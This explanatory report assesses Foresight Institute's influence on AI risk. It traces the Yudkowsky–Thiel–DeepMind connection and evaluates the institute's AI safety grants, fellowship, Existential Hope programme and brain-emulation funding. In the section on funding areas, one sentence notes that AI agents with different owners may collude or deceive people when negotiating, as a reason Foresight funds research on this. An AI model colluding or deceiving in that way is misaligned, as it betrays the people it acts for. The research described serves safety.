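In September Foresight held another gathering. Foresight Institute's *2000 Fall Foresight Gathering* (2000) lists Nosek's co-founder Peter Thiel speaking about PayPal at 1:30 on the Sunday afternoon and Yudkowsky speaking about AI at 3:45. The organisers warned that the programme might change, and even if both men spoke, they may not have met. But Foresight had scheduled them for the same stage that afternoon, five years before the dinner usually credited with introducing them.

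Foresight continued to give Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute a platform. Foresight's April 2001 gathering included a singularity interest group. The Singularity Institute advertised the group on Foresight's website, where it also announced that it could now accept tax-deductible donations. Yudkowsky spoke at another Foresight gathering in 2003. In October 2004, Peterson and Bostrom became the Singularity Institute's first two advisers.

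### The 2005 dinner and DeepMind

The best-known story about Foresight's influence comes from Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. Hagey reports that Yudkowsky met Thiel at a Foresight dinner in 2005 and that Thiel then began funding the Singularity Institute. The first Singularity Summit, a public conference on advanced AI, followed in 2006. In 2010 the founders of DeepMind, then a new AI company, met Thiel through the Summit, and he became one of their first major investors.

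The Singularity Institute probably got money sooner because of the dinner, and the dates fit well. In December 2005 Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 in donations to the group, and other donors gave enough over the next two months to claim the full match. That was a lot for the group, whose main 2004 appeal raised $35,000 in three months.

Thiel might well have found the Singularity Institute anyway. It had moved in February 2005 to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its supporters lived, and Kurzweil had joined its advisers. Thiel also liked this sort of cause. According to The New Atlantis, he told the 2009 Summit that getting on board was natural once he learned about the singularity. Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser* notes that he had given money to Foresight too, and he later promoted both groups to wealthy friends at a single event.

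This makes the dinner look replaceable, but Foresight less so, because some of the other ways Yudkowsky could have met Thiel also depended on the institute, including the September 2000 gathering.

The next link, from Thiel's money to the Summit, is weaker. Tyler Emerson, the Singularity Institute's director, had already helped organise a conference on accelerating technological change at Stanford. *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006), a press release circulated by Yudkowsky, names a Stanford academic programme as co-host. With an experienced organiser and a university partner, the group could probably have held a conference without Thiel, though perhaps a smaller one. Foresight people remained involved, and *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007) lists Peterson and Jacobstein as speakers alongside Thiel.

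By the time DeepMind's founders approached Thiel in 2010, the Summit was an established annual event. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were looking for an investor who would tolerate a very long-term project. Thiel was an obvious candidate, but he was a well-known venture capitalist, so they could have reached him some other way. They could also have found another investor.

If each of the three steps had a 50% chance of happening without the one before it, there would be about a one-in-eight chance that the dinner made the difference to DeepMind's meeting with Thiel. The 50% is only a guess, but the calculation shows how quickly an early event's share of the credit shrinks with each later step. Even a one-in-eight chance of affecting the early funding of a major AI company would still be a remarkable result for a dinner.

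### Did the network spread caution or speed?

If Foresight does get credit for DeepMind, it is not clear that this reduced risk. DeepMind became one of the leading AI developers, and OpenAI's founders started their own laboratory partly because they did not want Google, which had bought DeepMind, to dominate the field. On this view, the network's main effect was to encourage a race to develop AI.

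The Singularity Institute's early aims strengthen the objection. Foresight advertised Yudkowsky's September 2000 talk as a plan for bringing about machine intelligence "sooner". That same month, someone asked whether his institute intended to study the singularity or promote a belief system. *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* (Atkins, 2000) quotes his answer, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence."

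The enthusiasm for AI and the worry about it came from the same belief, that machines might soon surpass people. Someone who thought this impossible had no reason to work on making AI safe. Yudkowsky changed his mind between 2000 and 2003, when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The Singularity Institute published guidelines for "Friendly AI" on 14 June 2001, exactly a year after Foresight's guidelines for nanotechnology. The early Wikipedia article calls the two sets of guidelines analogous. Drexler praised the accompanying book, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), for starting to fill one of the "greatest remaining blank spots" in the picture of humanity's future.

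This is a good defence of the gatherings, where Voss and Bostrom were already discussing what could go wrong and Atkins found most participants too cautious. It works less well for DeepMind, because an investment in an AI company funds faster progress whatever its founders think about safety. The network very likely made more people take AI risk seriously, but it may also have brought the risk closer.

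### Smaller claims and later workshops

Foresight's supporters credit it with several other firsts. The best supported is coining the term "open source", which has little to do with AI risk. Peterson thought of it during a week of discussions about Netscape's plan to release the source code of its web browser. At a meeting that week, her colleague Todd Anderson used the phrase in passing, and a few minutes later someone else used it. The programmer Eric Raymond and the publisher Tim O'Reilly then did much to spread it.

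The claim about an early prediction market in 1994 is less well supported. People in such a market trade coupons that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a forecast. The 1994 date seems to belong to an online game that Ken Kittlitz and others based on Hanson's ideas. Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) says Foresight set up a market for its members in 1999.

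In 2000, traders in that market put the chance that someone would win Foresight's Grand Prize for molecular machinery by 2020 at 65–75%, which proved far too high. They also gave slightly better than even odds that the first intelligence in a computer would be a copy of a particular human brain. Today's AI systems were instead developed by training on large amounts of data. Foresight's members were early to take AI seriously, but they weren't especially good at predicting how it would be developed.

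The claim that Foresight hosted the "first serious" discussion of artificial general intelligence in 1997 probably refers to Gubrud's conference paper, which contains the earliest known use of that term. But in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good had written about machines that design better machines, and the novelist Vernor Vinge published his essay on the singularity in 1993. Gubrud's term didn't catch on at the time, and other researchers came up with it again a few years later.

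Foresight returned to the subject with a series of AI policy workshops between 2017 and 2020. These led to white papers such as *Artificial General Intelligence: Timeframes & Policy* (2017) and *Artificial General Intelligence: Coordination & Great Powers* (2018), which was about how rival countries might avoid an AI race. The workshops may have been useful to attendees, but it is hard to connect the papers to any law or company policy. The workshops also came too late to make AI risk a serious concern. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller in 2014, and by 2017 both DeepMind and OpenAI employed safety researchers.

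## Have its AI safety grants and newer programmes produced lasting work?

Foresight began funding AI safety research in August 2023. Some of its grantees have produced work that other people use, but many of them had larger funders or had started the work before Foresight funded them. The fellowship may have achieved more than the grants, but Foresight has published too little to confirm this.

### What Foresight funds and why

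Foresight looks for subjects it thinks other funders neglect. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) ruled out general research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and noted that many funders already focus on it.

Foresight's security grants fund work on protecting AI systems and the computers they run on. One approach is to give each program access only to what it needs, so that an attacker who takes over one part cannot reach the rest. Another is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

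Foresight also funds work on safe interaction among many AI agents. Agents with different owners may collude or deceive people when they negotiate, and researchers want to find arrangements that leave nobody worse off. In November 2024 Foresight added automated research and forecasting to the areas it funds, which covers tools that design experiments or estimate the chance of future events.

The most unusual area is neurotechnology, especially whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a brain as software. Researchers would scan a brain finely enough to see how its neurons connect, work out how each neuron responds to its inputs, and simulate the whole network. A cheaper "lo-fi" version would leave out most of the biological detail and train a model on recordings of behaviour and brain activity.

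Foresight argues that a mind copied from a person would start out with human values, while an AI built from scratch might not. In *Exciting announcement launching our grant for underexplored approaches to AI safety*, it hoped to speed up emulation enough for trustworthy digital minds to exist before dangerous AI appeared.

### From safety grants to AI Nodes

At first Foresight took grant applications at any time. It later moved to quarterly deadlines and required grantees to report twice a year on their spending and milestones. In early 2026, for its fortieth anniversary, it launched the AI Nodes. It explained in *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin* that computing power, talent and decisions about AI were at risk of becoming too centralised. People without a grant can apply to use the nodes' offices or computers. A partner organisation now runs a third hub in Cape Town.

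Foresight Institute's autumn 2026 grant call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, closed on 31 October and offered typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000. The call has three parts. The first is for computing hardware owned by individuals or communities. The second covers cooperation between people and AI systems, AI insurance, and independent bodies that assess AI risk. The third is for science that relies heavily on AI, including nanotechnology, brain emulation and biostasis, the preservation of bodies or tissue for later revival. Reviews take about three months, so Foresight has probably not chosen the grantees yet.

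Grantees must release their code, data and other outputs openly. That should make the results easier to check and reuse, but it could be awkward for a security project whose tools would also help attackers.

The programme has moved away from AI safety. In 2025 Foresight refused to fund medical research or anything else outside its safety areas. It now describes a safe transition to advanced AI and the science that AI makes possible as two connected problems. Yet it still judges applications partly on how much they would reduce existential risk from AI, and a biostasis project seems unlikely to do well on that measure.

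### How much it has given

The amounts Foresight has announced are hard to compare with what it has paid.

| Period | Announced budget | Amount awarded or paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No AI safety programme | $109,058 in grants of all kinds |
| First months, from August 2023 | About $1 million a year | About $440,000 to ten projects |
| 2024 | $1.5–2 million a year | $1,468,345 in grants of all kinds |
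| 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million a year | Not available |
| 2026 | About $3 million a year | Not available |

The $440,000 figure comes from *Increasing the funding distributed by Foresight Institute's AI safety grants*, an appeal that Foresight posted on Manifund, a website for charitable projects. In an earlier progress report, Foresight reported only three grants after three months, from more than eighty applications.

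The 2024 figures are consistent. Foresight Institute's *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants* gives the budget as $1.5 to $2 million a year. The institute's *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026) puts the cost of the AI safety programme at $1,521,588, close to the total for grants on the tax return that the website Civic Intelligence republishes.

The return names the recipients of only about half the grant money. Eleven named US organisations received $778,845, including $10,000 for the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which Foresight did not classify as a research grant. Another $596,000 went to unnamed recipients abroad and $93,500 to unnamed individuals. Listings that count only the named recipients, such as Grantable's *AI for Science & Safety Grants*, therefore miss almost half the total. The audited accounts give the cost of the programme but do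 not name any recipients.

Foresight now tells donors, in *Fund the science and technology of the future*, that it has awarded between $2 million and $5 million a year in AI safety grants since August 2023. It can't have paid out that much in 2023, when it spent $2.6 million in total, including more than $650,000 on pay, or in 2024, when all its grants came to less than $1.5 million. Foresight may be counting later instalments of multi-year grants, which it pays only when grantees meet their milestones.

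The 2025 budget of about $5 million was more than the whole organisation had spent in 2024. Foresight ended that year with $1.4 million set aside for AI safety, so it would have needed a lot of new money to meet the budget. By 2026 fundsforNGOs was listing the programme at about $3 million a year.

Much of the money comes from a few donors. According to the Manifund appeal, an unnamed donor was giving about $1 million a year. In 2024, one cryptocurrency gift worth almost $4.5 million made up more than half of all contributions. The donor restricted it to AI safety and an endowment. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds many AI safety groups, is a smaller supporter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommended that he give Foresight $175,000.

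### What the grantees produced

Foresight's list of past grantees includes some of the best-known researchers in AI safety and neuroscience, but it doesn't give grant amounts or results. An outsider has to judge each grant from what the recipient did and who else funded the work.

Benjamin Wilson's work at Metaculus, a forecasting website, is one of the easier cases to follow. Metaculus runs tournaments in which forecasting bots compete with each other and with professional forecasters. A bot reads a question, looks for relevant news and asks a language model for a probability. In early 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions. People outside Metaculus had entered 111 of the bots, so the tournament has users.

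It has also produced practical hints for people who build bots. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of this research, a survey from autumn 2025 found that the best of the winning bots tended to cap their predictions to avoid probabilities too close to 0% or 100%.

Foresight was a minor funder of this effort. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments* records a grant of $532,400 for comparing language models with people, and Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus about $11 million more to develop its platform. The largest grants Foresight mentions are a little over $300,000. Foresight's funding may have let Wilson start some work sooner, but the tournaments did not depend on it.

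Dawn Song's project at the University of California, Berkeley may have had wider use. Foresight describes it as a benchmark of how well AI agents can reproduce real software vulnerabilities, which matches CyberGym, a test that Song's group released in 2025. An agent receives a program's code and a description of a known flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. Anthropic has reported its Claude models' scores on the test. But Song was already a leading security researcher and could probably have found the money elsewhere.

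Lisa Thiergart leads the Security Level 5 Task Force, named after the top level of a scale for protecting AI systems against theft. It aims to keep out even the best-equipped government hackers. According to Foresight, its more than 50 participants include decision-makers at AI companies and chip suppliers. They are working on standards, which will matter only if companies adopt them. Foresight does not name any company that has done so.

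Some grantees were established long before the programme existed. Gernot Heiser's group in Sydney completed a famous proof in 2009 that the core of its seL4 operating system matched its specification. OpenMined, which makes software for studying private data without exposing it, dates from 2017. Foresight may have paid for useful additions to their work, but it deserves no credit for what they achieved before the grants.

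AI Digest, a younger project, is best known for AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a chat room and pursue goals such as raising money for charity. Sage Future, the nonprofit behind AI Digest, received a recommendation for $170,000 in Tallinn's 2025 round. Foresight's list does not show which AI Digest projects Foresight supported or how much it gave.

Even less is public about the largest named payment in 2024, $145,419 to Empiriqal, a Delaware nonprofit, for a "research grant". The tax return does not describe the project, and Empiriqal does not appear among the affiliations on the list of past grantees. Grantees can ask Foresight to keep their work private, so the lack of information is not evidence that the project failed. But the payment was almost a tenth of the year's grant money, and donors have no obvious way to find out what it funded.

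### Small grants and famous names

A common worry is that programmes like this spread money too thinly. Foresight's nine research grants to named US organisations in 2024 averaged about $83,000. By comparison, the 11 grantees in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* shared more than $5 million, an average of over $450,000.

Foresight partly agreed with this criticism in its Manifund appeal. It thought its first ten projects could have made good use of $2.4 million, more than five times what it gave them. It also could not afford to fund 12 other applications it considered worthy. It might have done better to fund fewer projects more fully.

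Foresight defends small, quick grants as a way for researchers to try an idea before anyone else will pay for it. This is reasonable for someone working alone, since those first ten grants averaged $44,000, which could cover several months.

The case that Foresight's grants made a difference is less convincing for large organisations. In 2024 Foresight paid $107,110 to FAR AI, a safety research group, and $70,000 to MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers. A year later Tallinn's funding round recommended $919,000 for FAR AI, most of it on condition that other donors matched it, and $289,000 for MATS. An established group can still have an untested project that nobody else wants to fund, and Foresight does favour teams with proven expertise. But to show that its grants mattered, Foresight would have to explain what each group did with the money that the group would not have done otherwise.

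Foresight said in its Manifund appeal that some of the money for administration would pay for an evaluation of the programme's impact. No evaluation seems to have appeared, and the anniversary stories that Foresight is collecting can't replace one. The institute should have much of the information it needs for an evaluation, because grantees send it progress reports.

### The fellowship

Foresight has supported 272 fellows since 2017. The one-year fellowship offers mentors, introductions to funders, travel to conferences and help with visas, but no regular stipend. Foresight is trying to raise an endowment to fund stipends, because many fellows say early project funding is their biggest obstacle.

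Foresight's fellowship has impressive alumni. Ben Garfinkel directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Jeffrey Ladish runs Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. Nora Ammann runs a programme on safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British government research agency. Thiergart was also a fellow, and Foresight helped her get a US visa. This help is better evidence of influence than a conference invitation, because people often have to move to the US to take a job there.

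Most of the other success stories are harder to interpret, because Foresight now accepts only 6% of applicants, and people who get through such a selective process would often do well without Foresight's help. For the 2024 fellowship, applications doubled and the acceptance rate fell from 30% to 9%, so Foresight must have rejected many people it would have accepted a year earlier. It could compare their careers with those of the fellows it accepted, and even a rough comparison would be more informative than a list of famous alumni.

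### Existential Hope and the technology maps

The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord introduced the term "existential hope" in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015). It means the chance of an event, the counterpart to an existential catastrophe, after which the expected value of the future is much higher than before. Foresight uses the name for a programme that promotes attractive visions of the future through podcasts, art, newsletters and videos.

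The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, recommended $1 million for the programme, according to its *Foresight Institute* (2023). Its *Foresight Institute* (2026) shows another $485,000 from its 2025 grants. Together these sums are slightly more than Foresight paid out in grants in 2024. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* lists a further $247,000 for a course on imagining future worlds.

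The programme has found an audience. Foresight reported a 30% rise in podcast listeners in 2023, and a 2025 competition for hopeful memes drew nearly 400 entries for a $10,000 prize pool. But the Future of Life Institute was paying for visions that could "guide beneficial technological development", and Foresight's appeal to donors names no company, laboratory or government that changed its plans because of such a vision. The programme might have changed the public mood in ways nobody can measure, but the funding was a lot to spend on that possibility.

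Foresight's technology trees are maps that break a field such as longevity research into its main goals, obstacles and organisations, so that newcomers can see where work is needed. They are a smaller and cheaper version of the 2007 nanotechnology roadmap. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* includes support for them. Foresight said that year that several communities were using the maps to plan research, but it did not name them.

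Foresight no longer mentions the maps or the Longevity Prize in its appeal to donors. It launched the prize with three partners in 2023 and hoped to follow it with prizes for measurement methods and clinical trial designs. Neither programme seems to have become a lasting part of its work.

### Brain emulation

Foresight has made a longer commitment to brain emulation, for which it held an endowment of $2,027,648 at the end of 2024. Spending 4% a year, a common rate for endowments, would provide about $81,000 annually, or roughly one AI Node grant. The fund could sustain a small amount of research when other donors lose interest, but it could not pay for an emulation project by itself.

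One of Foresight's recent grants shows how early the field still is. Edward Boyden of MIT and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania want to simulate the whole brain of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with only 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but the diagram does not show how strongly each neuron affects the others or how it responds to different signals. Boyden and Kording's project is meant to supply that information.

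E11 Bio, another grantee, is working on mapping the brain's wiring. Its method gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which acts as a barcode. Software can then tell which fragments in a crowded image belong to the same cell, which is very slow to do by hand. The method could be valuable to neuroscience even if nobody ever emulates a human brain. But E11 Bio started in 2021, two years before Foresight's AI safety grants.

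Critics of emulation worry that it could make AI more dangerous. Discoveries about how neurons compute might help companies build more capable AI long before anyone copies a whole person. A finished emulation would also be software, so its owner could run it faster than a human brain, make thousands of copies or alter its motives. It might then lose the human values that were the reason for building it.

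Foresight has taken the concern seriously. It supports speeding up protective technologies relative to harmful ones. In 2023 it invited proposals on why brain emulation might not help, and in 2024 it held a workshop on the timing and risks of emulation. But its open-source rule now makes it harder to keep a risky discovery away from AI developers.

The danger from these grants is probably small. AI companies have made rapid progress without copying brains, and a modest amount of worm neuroscience is unlikely to change their plans. For much the same reason, such research is unlikely to lead to human brain emulation before advanced AI arrives.
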